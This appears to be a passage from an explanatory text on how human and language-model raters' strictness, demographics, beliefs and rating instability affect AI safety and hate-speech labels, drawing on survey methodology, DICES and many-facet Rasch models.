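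The same confusion can arise with raters. If every rater would flag the same 40% of answers about drugs and the same 10% of answers about pests, a rater whose queue is 80% drugs and 20% pests will flag 34% of answers. One with the opposite mix will flag 16%. The first looks about twice as strict, although the two would agree on every answer. Assigning answers to raters at random removes this difference on average, and random assignment is much easier online than in door-to-door surveys. A developer may still have a good reason not to do it, such as wanting nurses to rate answers to medical questions. The developer then cannot tell from the raw flag rates whether nurses are stricter or their questions are more dangerous.

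When random allocation is impossible, a statistical substitute may help. *The anchoring method* describes a way to adjust for differences between interviewers' respondents by using a second variable, the anchor, that interviewers are unlikely to influence. For a US health survey, the researchers used age, gender, race and education as anchors for people's ratings of their own health. With age alone, a simple version of the model would be:

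health rating = average + interviewer effect + personal difference,

age = average + personal difference.

The two personal differences may be correlated, but only the health rating has an interviewer effect. If one interviewer's respondents report poor health and are also unusually old, the model can attribute part of their poor health to age and only the rest to the interviewer.

Anchoring works well only if the anchor is strongly related to the answer and free of interviewer influence. Few variables meet both conditions. Even age may be imperfect, because people sometimes round it or claim to be younger, although interviewers have no obvious way of causing this. The method also cannot correct for differences that the anchors miss, so its developers do not consider it a replacement for random allocation.

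For raters, an anchor would have to be something known about each request before they saw it. A danger score from an independent panel of doctors might work, provided the panel had not used the same guidelines. Without such a score, a developer might wrongly retrain a careful rater who had received the most dangerous requests. The researchers who developed the anchoring method warn that interviewers in difficult areas could be treated unfairly in the same way.

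Neither method finds a bias that everyone shares, such as the extra caution from the medication guideline in the earlier example.

### Is a rater an interviewer or a respondent?

Survey researchers who study AI training data have compared raters to both respondents and interviewers. In *Insights from Survey Methodology Can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) compare rating to answering a web survey. Raters and respondents both read a question on a screen, decide what it means, think of relevant information, form a judgment and fit it to the options offered, and both may take shortcuts when they get tired. In slides for a 2026 course, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter put "annotator effects" where a survey would have interviewer effects. This makes the rater more like an interviewer, someone who stands between the thing measured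 and the record.

The choice affects what counts as an error. In a survey about television, the true answer belongs to the respondent, who watched for a certain number of hours. In labeling, as Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, the usual assumption is that the true answer belongs to the item. Their basic model is:

label = true label of the item + difficulty of the item + rater's stable tendency + momentary error.

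A rater without medical training might reject a true statement about vitamin D every time, which would be a stable tendency. A tired rater might get a question about Venus right in the morning and wrong in the afternoon, which would be a momentary error. Under this model, strictness counts as an error, just as an interviewer's doubtful tone does.

But Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks in which the true label differs from person to person, such as judging hate speech. Judging whether a stranger should get an answer about dangerous morphine doses may be another. A rater who always prefers the refusal could be expressing a considered opinion, in which case the similarity among that rater's choices would reflect the rater's values. The design effect would be the same under either view. If the raters are respondents, the developer's 100,000 choices record the opinions of only 50 people.

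The comparison between raters and interviewers is weakest for race and gender. An interviewer's race or gender affects survey answers because respondents notice it and adjust what they say. A rater has no respondent. The two answers about morphine are the same text whether a man or a woman reads them, so survey evidence on interviewers' gender gives no reason to expect men and women to rate them differently. If they do, the cause must be something in the raters, such as their experience or values. Raters may still try to please someone, most likely the client who wrote the guidelines and decides whether to keep paying them.

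Even in surveys, interviewers can get different answers without people adjusting what they say. *Race of Interviewer Effects in Telephone Surveys*, which examined polls before the 2008 US presidential election, cautions that such differences are not necessarily due to lying. Olson and colleagues note that refusal rates vary greatly between interviewers, so two interviewers may interview different kinds of people.

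Something similar can happen among raters, but because they choose the work. Eckman and colleagues imagine a cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. This person may be unusually willing to label photographs of possible violations and unusually quick to see one. If many raters are like this, the pool will be biased even with perfect random allocation. Safety work could in principle attract people who worry about dangerous answers, or repel them because they find the material upsetting, and we can't tell which from this argument alone.

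The correlation is probably higher for raters than the 0.02 used in the earlier arithmetic, at least on divisive topics, because an interviewer only influences other people's answers, whereas a rater supplies every answer personally. In the earlier example of a pool split between raters like Ann and raters like Carla, the correlation would be 0.38 on drug questions, and 100,000 comparisons from 50 raters would provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. That pool was invented to make the effect easy to see, but a developer who records which rater made each comparison could calculate the actual correlation.

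The importance of the question probably carries over best from surveys to preference labeling. Eckman and colleagues expect opinion-based labels to be more sensitive to context and raters' characteristics than factual ones, and they regard the labels used in reinforcement learning as inherently matters of opinion. People often form an opinion only when someone asks for it, using whatever cues are at hand. In a survey, some of those cues come from the interviewer, while raters get theirs from the guidelines, the page layout and the answers they have just read.

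### Ratings without settled opinions

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The paper distinguishes them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from real considerations and which may differ the next time they are asked.

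They looked for both in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored material on 100-point scales. They counted one person's scores for very similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were. One person scored the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

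The team examined 44 PRISM cases in which the repeated material was identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The scores in all 44 cases already differed by 15 points or more, so these counts do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also required judgment, because a score of 10 for a greeting might come from someone with no opinion about it or from someone who was not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

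In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filtered raters for consistency as ordinary quality control could therefore end up with a stricter pool without intending to. Demographic and psychological characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so balancing the pool by age or politics would probably not prevent this shift.

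The scale may partly explain the link between consistency and strictness, because someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. The link therefore does not establish that careful people are stricter by nature, or that the stricter verdicts are more accurate. Raters also scored single prompts rather than comparing a refusal with a helpful answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering would improve a reward model.

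An unstable preference can still be useful. If a rater would choose the helpful answer about morphine three times out of four, a reward model can learn this as a weak preference. This becomes a problem when the fourth choice depends on something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. A developer can check for this by repeating some comparisons, changing the order or rewording the request. But Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such checks cannot reveal that raters understand an instruction differently. A rater who consistently took "harmful" to include any mention of a lethal dose would pass every check.

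## Which raters judge which conversations unsafe

To find out whether some groups of raters are stricter than others, researchers need many people to rate the same material, but most datasets have only three to five raters per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google dataset with about 70 to 120 ratings for each conversation. The conversations come from people trying to provoke Google's chatbot LaMDA into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply against a long list of safety questions, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe.

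In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the person returned. Of 104 raters, all in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) that 36% of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. They suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject.

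With groups this small, the gap of 34 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 27 points. The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration, and among 350 conversations, a few would show a gap this large by chance even if the two groups judged conversations the same way. The conversation is therefore only weak evidence of a group difference, though it is a plausible example of one.

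We also can't tell from this what a model would learn from either group, because the raters saw only one reply and had no refusal to compare it with. A White rater who called the reply safe might still have preferred one that asked what the person meant. Every study in this section has the same limitation, since they all measure what people flag and not refusals.

### Separating the rater from the conversation

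Homan and colleagues combined three rounds of ratings, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, with 60 to 104 ratings per conversation. Raw flag rates would be misleading because the rounds had different raters and the third also had different conversations, so they used a Bayesian multilevel model, which estimates the effects of raters, conversations and groups at the same time.

For each rating, the model adds up how alarming raters in general find the conversation, how strict this rater is in general, the effects of the round and of the rater's race, gender, age and education, and random noise. The rater answers "unsure" if the total passes a first threshold and "unsafe" if it also passes a second. Each estimate comes with a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

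The paper calls its estimates odds ratios, but they are exponentials of coefficients from a probit model, so they are not ratios of odds. The table gives the coefficients themselves, from the model without interactions. A coefficient of 1 means a shift of one standard deviation of the model's random noise. The last column converts each shift into the chance that a typical rater in the first round calls a typical conversation unsafe. For a White man with a college degree, that chance is 6%.

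| Group | Compared with | Shift toward "unsafe" | 95% interval | Chance of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | White | +1.12 | 0.78 to 1.48 | 33% |
| Indigenous | White | +0.82 | 0.21 to 1.44 | 23% |
| Latine | White | +0.25 | −0.12 to 0.62 | 9% |
| Black | White | +0.13 | −0.24 to 0.53 | 7% |
| East Asian | White | −0.64 | −1.01 to −0.27 | 1% |
| Women | Men | +0.22 | −0.02 to 0.46 | 9% |

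Younger raters flagged more conversations as unsafe. The shift between the oldest and youngest of three age groups was 0.57, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.71. One passage of the paper reverses the direction, but its tables and discussion support this one. Black and White raters did not clearly differ overall, despite the gap on the lynching conversation. Either that gap was partly chance, or Black raters are stricter on some subjects and not on others.

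The large figure for South Asian raters also comes mostly from the third round. When the researchers let the effect of race vary with gender, age, education and round, South Asian men in the first round differed little from White men (+0.24, from −0.20 to 0.69), but the extra shift for South Asian raters in the third round was 1.20 (0.55 to 1.85). That round had only 21 Asian raters in total. All its raters were in the US, while the first two rounds included raters in India, and the model has no term for country. The estimate could therefore reflect ethnicity, country, the new conversations or a few strict raters.

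The effect of gender varied by race. East Asian women flagged conversations as unsafe less often than the separate effects of race and gender would predict (−0.77, interval −1.46 to −0.08). South Asian women probably flagged them more often than predicted, but the interval includes zero (+0.45, interval −0.14 to 1.04).

Individual raters also differed widely. In a version of the model without demographics, raters' general strictness had a standard deviation of about 0.85, nearly four times the gap between women and men. Differences between raters made up about 28% of the total variation on the model's scale, compared with a typical 2% for survey interviewers. If preference comparisons were clustered by rater to the same degree, labels from 50 raters could provide no more information than about 180 independent labels, however many each rater gave. Comparisons are probably less clustered, because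 part of a rater's strictness would cancel out when the rater compares two answers.

### Stricter on everything, or more sensitive to harm?

How much of the effect would cancel out depends on whether strict raters are like Ben in the earlier example, who marked down every answer about drugs, or like Carla, who gave more weight to risk. The DICES data can roughly distinguish the two because Google staff labeled the harm in many of the conversations as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme. A group of raters like Ben would flag more conversations than other groups at every level, while for a group like Carla the gap would widen as the harm increased.

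For White raters, the tendency to flag a conversation rose with its degree of harm, by 0.40 on the model's scale (0.25 to 0.55). The rise was steeper for Indigenous raters by 0.23 (0.03 to 0.43). They had an estimated 20% chance of flagging a benign conversation and a 53% chance of flagging an extreme one, a gap of 33 points, compared with 11 for White raters. But there were only 10 Indigenous raters, and they came from very different peoples. The data did not establish a difference in steepness between White raters and any other group. For Black raters, the estimated difference was almost exactly zero (−0.01, from −0.14 to 0.11).

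Most of the measured group differences therefore look more like Ben's than Carla's, which suggests that ratings of single replies overstate how differently these groups would train a model. The test is indirect, though, because it compares replies in different conversations, whereas preference tuning compares two replies to the same prompt.

### Strictness that changes with the subject

Homan and colleagues did not include topic, which is distinct from degree of harm, in their model. The staff also labeled topics, and about 22% of the 350 conversations in the third round concerned race, 14% politics and 7% medicine. The clearest evidence on topic comes from research on offensive language.

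Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing but no slurs, and five used African American English without being vulgar or prejudiced. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs. Three traits went with *lower* ratings of offensiveness for the prejudiced posts and *higher* ratings for the vulgar ones:

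| Trait of the rater | Correlation, anti-Black posts | Correlation, vulgar posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | +0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | +0.11 |

A single strictness score could not describe these raters. If a company replaced some of its raters with more traditional ones, its data would probably contain more flags for swearing and fewer for racism, but the overall flag rate might not change.

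The results for dialect were weaker. In the first study, no rater trait predicted how offensive people found the posts in African American English, and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were only very slightly more likely to call them racist (a correlation of 0.09). In a second study, 173 raters judged 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters found the dialect posts more offensive and more racist, but some of these posts also contained swearing or slurs. Black and White raters did not differ detectably on dialect in either study.

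Raters' beliefs predicted how offensive they found the anti-Black posts far better than their race did. Raters who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale tended to find the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59, a difference that accounts for about 1% of the variation. A pool of raters with the right share of each race could therefore still be badly unbalanced in the beliefs that matter for a topic.

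Sap and colleagues asked people for their own opinions and didn't define toxicity, so detailed guidelines might narrow the gaps between raters. The researchers also point out that some earlier hate speech projects chose workers for their liberal views, which would reduce disagreement without making the pool of workers more typical.

A small study by Larimore and colleagues, cited in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), found that White and non-White raters differed especially on tweets about police brutality, antiracist politics and empowering history. Goyal and colleagues gave the same comments to African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters in neither group, and found that the groups' ratings differed significantly on comments related to identity.

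*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are strictest about attacks on their own group, using 135,556 labels from 8,472 people and information about both the rater and the target of each post. It compared the labels that two groups gave to the same posts. Prevalence is how often the labels differ. Intensity is how one-sided the differences are, from −1 if the first group is more lenient every time they differ to +1 if it is stricter every time. If two groups agree on 80 of 100 labels, and the first is stricter on 15 and more lenient on 5, prevalence is 0.20 and intensity is (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5.

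For 29 identities, the researchers compared people who shared the target's identity with people who did not. They found a significant difference for 16 identities. People who shared the identity were stricter for 10 of these and more lenient for the other 6. Most intensities were between −0.25 and 0.25. Shared identity thus tends to make raters slightly stricter, with many exceptions. Some of the strongest effects involved transgender raters and targets.

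The results varied more across individual combinations of rater group and target group. Of 1,950 combinations, 900 showed a significant difference. For example, transgender women were stricter about attacks on gay, lesbian and bisexual people, while atheists and young adults were more lenient about attacks on deaf and blind people. The threshold for significance was loose (10%, after correcting for the number of tests), and with this much data even small differences can pass it. The count shows that the target often matters, but not that the effect is usually large. A Rasch analysis of identity and target can also test whether the target matters, while allowing for each rater's general severity.

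The findings on age suggest that such results may not carry over from one kind of material to another. Older people flagged more among these hate speech raters, but Homan and colleagues found the reverse for chatbot conversations. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that younger people flagged less because they are used to the rough language of social media. That explanation would not apply to a chatbot's polite replies, so both findings may be right. A developer who used hate speech research to adjust a chatbot's safety ratings for age could make the imbalance worse.

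Developers cannot easily solve the problem by asking a language model to play different kinds of rater. Giorgi and colleagues gave Solar, an open model, the demographic profile of the person who gave each label and had it rate the same posts. Significant differences appeared in only 65 of the 1,950 combinations. Where both the people and the model showed a difference, the direction and strength of the model's difference were unrelated to those of the people's.

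### How much do demographic labels explain?

Some researchers doubt that demographics are much use for explaining ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. Their five datasets, which included the 350 DICES conversations, covered 2,614 raters. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

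For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For new raters, demographics hardly helped.

The researchers then found that the small gain for familiar raters was concentrated among people with a unique combination of traits, such as the only White millennial woman with a college degree in the DICES data. Raters with common profiles showed no consistent gain. The model had apparently used the profile to identify the individual rater, and had learned how that one woman rates rather than how women or millennials rate.

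In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach the opposite conclusion and argue that earlier studies missed the effect by looking at one trait at a time. Their model combines traits such as education, politics, age, race and sexuality, and learns to place raters who give similar labels close together. On hate speech, it scored 0.725 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while a model given only the text scored 0.415.

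Most of that gap seems to have little to do with demographics. The text-only model learned from majority verdicts but had to predict individual labels. Its score also depended heavily on the software that turned the text into numbers. With two common alternatives, BERT and RoBERTa, it scored about 0.70 and the demographic model about 0.71, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. On toxic comments, adding demographics produced a larger gain of 0.03 to 0.04. But the researchers separated only the texts used for training and testing, so the same raters could appear in both sets. A detailed profile could have identified individual raters here too, and only a test on new raters would rule that out.

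Homan and colleagues emphasize demographics, but their model's results fit the skeptical view that demographics add little once individual differences between raters are accounted for. The model captured 58.8% of the variation in ratings using only the rater and the conversation, and 60.4% with race, gender, age, education and round added. Letting race interact with the other traits did not change the second figure.

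Even so, a trait that barely helps predict individual raters' judgments can matter for a pool of raters. Suppose 25% of one group and 40% of another would flag a certain reply. Knowing someone's group doesn't improve a guess about whether they will flag it, because the best guess for either group is that they won't. But replacing a pool drawn from the first group with one drawn from the second raises the flag rate by 15 percentage points. Orlikowski and colleagues measured how well traits predict individual judgments, while a developer who wants to know how the pool affects a model needs to measure how traits change the pool's flag rate. Their test on new raters was also limited for safety, where the model could learn from only 86 people.

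The skeptics' evidence counts most against the idea that a few demographic quotas make a pool of raters representative. Two pools with the same shares by race, age and gender could differ considerably in strictness because they contain different people.

### Who becomes a rater

None of these studies could assign people a race or beliefs, so none can show that either one makes raters stricter. Conservative raters may differ from liberal ones in age, religion, region and the websites they use. Researchers can adjust statistically only for the traits they recorded.

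The raters also chose to do this work. Those for Sap and colleagues and for the hate speech data were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and Google's were paid contractors. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another would flag a certain reply, but the people in the first group who find such material most upsetting turn the job down. The gap among raters could then shrink to almost nothing. That gap is still the relevant one for a developer who hires in the same marketplace, but the developer can't infer from it what the wider public would say.

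Companies then select among the people who apply. Goyal and colleagues had a contractor test candidates on 50 questions with set answers, require at least 75% accuracy and pick the highest scorers. To avoid teaching candidates the "right" answer, they left out ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying. The test could still have favored people who shared the researchers' general view of toxicity. Homan and colleagues removed 31 raters as unreliable. One warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often, which can mean carelessness or a sincere but uncommon standard. The researchers checked each case by hand, but it isn't always possible to tell the two apart this way.

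Selecting raters for agreement with the people who write the guidelines might matter more than the demographic mix, because those people can have quite different standards from the raters who apply them. Google's safety experts, who define its rater guidelines, also judged the 350 DICES conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Part of this gap comes from majority voting, which counts a reply as safe even if 45% of raters flag it. But if Google had hired only raters who agreed with its experts, as OpenAI partly did when it screened its contractors, the pool would almost certainly have been stricter, whatever its mix of race, age and gender.

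## Measuring how a rater's strictness changes with the topic

A rater who flags many answers about drugs might be especially strict about drugs, might be strict about everything, or might have been given more objectionable answers by chance. These explanations are hard to tell apart when only a few people have rated each text.

Schools face the same problem when different examiners mark different students' essays. In the late 1980s, John Linacre extended the Rasch model, a statistical model for exams, to cover examiners as well as students and questions. In his many-facet Rasch model, a facet is anything that can raise or lower a rating.

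### One rating in four terms

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), researchers in Berkeley, applied this model to online comments in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. For a dataset called the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, they paid about 10,000 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was respectful, whether it dehumanized a group and whether it called for killing the group's members. Most questions offered five answers, from mild to extreme.

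The Rasch model splits every answer into four terms:

log[ P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1) ] = text − question − rater − threshold.

The left side is the log odds that the rater picks one answer rather than the next milder one, for example "strongly agree" rather than "agree". All the terms on the right are in logits.

- The text term is the comment's hatefulness.
- The question term is the question's difficulty, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before raters give it high answers. It ran from −2.62 for the question about the comment's general sentiment to 3.11 for the one about genocide.
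- The rater term is the severity parameter, the reverse of strictness.
- The threshold shows how hard one step between answers is compared with the question's other steps.

One comment in the corpus, which swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language, had an estimated hatefulness of 1.18. The question of whether a comment is hate speech had a difficulty of 0.86. It had only two answers in this analysis, so there is a single step, and its threshold is 0. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log odds of "yes" are 1.18 − 0.86 − 0 − 0 = 0.32, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.32)), or 58%. The probability falls to 34% for a rater with a severity of 1 and rises to 79% for one with a severity of −1.

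The rater term is the same for every comment, so if two raters' severities differ by 1, their odds of flagging a comment should differ by a factor of 2.7, whether it is about immigrants, women or Muslims. If that factor changes with the topic, the raters' strictness does too.

### How shared texts put raters on one scale

Even the Rasch model can't separate how strict the raters are from how dangerous the answers are if one contractor's raters see only answers about drugs and another's see only answers about household pests. Adding 1 to the strictness of every rater in one group and 1 to the score of every answer they read would leave all the model's predictions unchanged.

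Shared texts solve this problem, even for two raters who have no text in common. If the texts that Ann and Ben both rated show that her severity is 0.5 lower than his, and the texts that Ben and Carla both rated show that his is 0.8 lower than hers, then Ann's is 1.3 lower than Carla's. The errors in these estimates add up, however, so long chains of raters give poor comparisons.

Kennedy and colleagues assigned comments so that all raters and comments would be linked in one network. Each worker rated 26 comments, six from a small reference set and 20 ordinary ones. Each reference comment received 500 to 1,200 ratings, while each ordinary comment received only about four. Any two raters or comments in the network were at most six links apart, and typically about four. Each worker also received comments from across the range of hatefulness.

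Even a perfectly linked network doesn't fix the zero point, so it can't reveal a shift that all the raters share. If a guideline made every rater stricter about drugs, the analysis would give the texts about drugs higher scores and leave its estimates of the raters' severity unchanged.

### Why high agreement is not enough

High agreement can reflect a shared bias, as it did with the medication guideline. Kennedy and colleagues add that two consistent raters with very different severities should disagree. In the example of the insulted immigrant, raters with severities of −1 and 1 would give different answers 59% of the time, even though both behave as the Rasch model predicts.

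Some agreement statistics do not measure severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese-language school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' marks correlated with human marks about equally well, at 0.47 to 0.56, even though the harshest model's marks averaged 219 points below the most generous one's. The correlations could be similar despite this gap because a correlation stays the same if a judge takes 200 points off every essay.

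Raters can also agree closely when the answer scale is working badly. In a five-answer question, the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take more hatefulness than the step from "neither" to "agree". If the estimated thresholds for these steps are in the wrong order, at least one of the middle answers is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found thresholds without any overall order when nine language models answered the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, which means the models were not using the five answers as five ordered steps. Yet their agreement on the violence question was a respectable 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

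### Three tests for differential rater functioning

Differential rater functioning occurs when a rater's severity changes with the kind of content. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used three tests to look for it in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, mainly to find out whether a rater's severity depended on the race of the people a comment was about.

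The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the comments targeting Black people and another to those targeting White people, using the same question difficulties in both. Each rater who had seen both kinds of comment then had two severities. The rater's lean is the severity for White-targeting comments minus the severity for Black-targeting ones. If a rater's severity is 0.6 for White-targeting comments and 0.1 for Black-targeting ones, the lean is 0.5, and the rater's odds of giving a more hateful answer are e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as high when a comment targets Black people.

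**Rater-by-target terms.** A single model covers all the comments. Each rater keeps one severity, and the equation gains an adjustment for each combination of rater and target:

log odds = text − question − rater − threshold + adjustment(rater, target).

A t-test then shows whether the adjustment differs from zero by more than chance would explain. This is the most useful test for a manager who wants to find and talk to individual raters with a strong lean.

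**Group-by-target terms** give all raters in a group the same adjustment for a given target. With eight racial categories for raters and the same eight for targets, there are 64 adjustments. Pooling raters makes it possible to study small groups, but it hides differences between the people in them.

### What the tests found among human raters

Sachdeva and colleagues had 19,686 ratings of comments targeting Black people and 7,333 of comments targeting White people. They identified 4,276 raters who had rated both. Black raters had a median lean of 0.35 logits and White raters had a median lean of −0.03, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00013).

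For the median Black rater, the odds of rating a comment as more hateful were therefore 1.42 times as high when it targeted Black people as when it targeted White people. For the median White rater, they were 0.97 times as high. The effect is modest. At odds of 1.42, a rater who would otherwise be evenly split between two neighboring answers would choose the one that rates the comment as more hateful 59% of the time.

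The zero point of a Rasch scale is a convention, so a lean only shows how a rater compares with the others, and White raters were the majority group. The figure of −0.03 therefore doesn't show that White raters applied the same standard to both kinds of comment. The meaningful result is the gap of 0.38 between the two medians.

Individual leans varied widely, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Part of that spread must be measurement error, because the 4,276 raters each rated, on average, at most 1.7 comments targeting White people and 4.6 targeting Black people. As a rough guide, if every answer were an independent choice between two equally likely options, a severity estimated from n answers would have a standard error of 2/√n. With ten questions per comment, the standard error of a typical lean would be 0.57, which is larger than the median lean of Black raters. The medians are much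 more reliable because each is based on many people.

The rater-by-target terms correlated at 0.77 with the leans from the separate fits, and most did not differ significantly from zero. Among the terms that passed a loose threshold (p < 0.10), White raters tended to be less sensitive to comments targeting Black people, and Black raters to comments targeting White people. If no rater had a lean, about a tenth of all terms would still pass that threshold by chance, but they would not follow this pattern by race.

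The researchers estimated the group-by-target terms from 55,603 ratings of comments that targeted any racial group. Raters in most groups judged comments more hateful when the comments targeted their own group. This effect was statistically significant for White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters, but not for Latinx raters, although they had rated many comments about their own group. Most of the terms for comments about other groups were small and not significant. Giorgi and colleagues' comparison of labels also found that raters were slightly stricter about attacks on their own group, but it used the same corpus, so it is not independent confirmation.

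Raters' leans also varied with traits other than race. The clearest difference was among liberal, independent and conservative raters (p = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵), with liberals more sensitive than conservatives to comments targeting Black people. Non-religious raters were more sensitive than Christians, women more than men, and queer raters more than straight ones. Income and education made no detectable difference. Being Black correlated only weakly with being liberal, non-religious, female or queer, so race can't account for these results. They fit Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs can predict ratings better than race does.

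A conventional quality check would have missed this. On the hate speech question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65 among Black raters and 0.69 among White raters. Raters agreed with others in their own group to about the same degree in both groups, but that doesn't show whether the two groups differed from each other.

There are also problems with how the comments were sorted by target. The workers who rated a comment also decided whom it targeted, and they agreed only moderately on this, with an alpha of 0.67 for race. Some comments targeted several groups at once. One example in the paper insults a Black woman for both her race and her sex, and the analysis by race would count any extra sensitivity to sexism as sensitivity to racism.

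None of the tests can show which raters were right. Kennedy and colleagues call a rater's severity a bias and want to remove its effect from the scores. Sachdeva and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, avoid the word "bias" because there is no agreed true answer. They argue that the majority group should, where needed, learn to be as sensitive as the people the comments are about. That argument depends on a view about whose experience counts, so a developer could accept all of the paper's measurements and still reject the argument.

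### Language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same ten questions to nine language models. They kept the comment scores and question difficulties derived from human ratings and estimated each model's severity on that scale. The human scores provide an outside standard, which a single pool of raters lacks, so a shift shared by all the language models becomes visible.

All nine flagged more readily than the median human rater. The table shows their severities on 70 reference comments, each rated by more than 200 people. The third column converts each severity into the chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers when a rater with a severity of 0 would pick each half the time. The last column is for a second experiment with the questions in reverse order.

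| Language model | Severity | Chance of the more hateful answer | Significant shift when the question order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% | no |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% | yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% | no |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% | yes |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% | yes |
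| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% | yes |

Replacing GPT-5.4 with Llama 3.3 70B as a rater would roughly triple the odds that the rater gives a more hateful answer to each question, even under the same guidelines. In a larger set of 33 language models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of capability). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that this could reflect changes in training, the spread of reasoning models or better judgment, but they can't tell which from their data.

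A single severity also hides large differences between questions, and whether an AI rater is stricter than people can depend on the question. All nine language models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally more reluctant than their overall severity would predict to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. For the comment that told an immigrant to learn the language, 65% of human raters said it was dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the language models. About 88% of both people and language models thought a comment describing violence against disabled people called for violence, but 75% of people and 11% of language models thought it called for genocide. The researchers think language models read specific questions literally and apply the general label to almost any negative remark near the name of a group, perhaps because of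 safety training.

To test for sensitivity to the target, Sachdeva and Boudol used 5,990 comments about 14 groups, defined by gender, race, religion or sexuality. Of the 126 combinations of language model and target, 82 showed a significant adjustment. Chance alone would produce about 13 at the loosest threshold marked in the paper (10%). They subtract the adjustment instead of adding it, as in the 2022 paper, so an odds ratio above 1 in their charts means the language model flags *less* readily.

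All nine language models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity would predict, and most did the same for comments about Jews. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to flag less than predicted and the weaker ones more. Switching to a more capable AI rater could therefore change how strictly some topics are treated relative to others, as well as the overall flag rate.

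The test could detect much smaller leans in the language models than in people, because each language model rated almost 6,000 comments and each worker rated 26. So although most of the language models' adjustments were significant and most of the human ones were not, this doesn't show that language models lean more than people do. This is one of the few ways in which AI raters are easier to study than people, since a developer can have them rate as many texts as the test requires.

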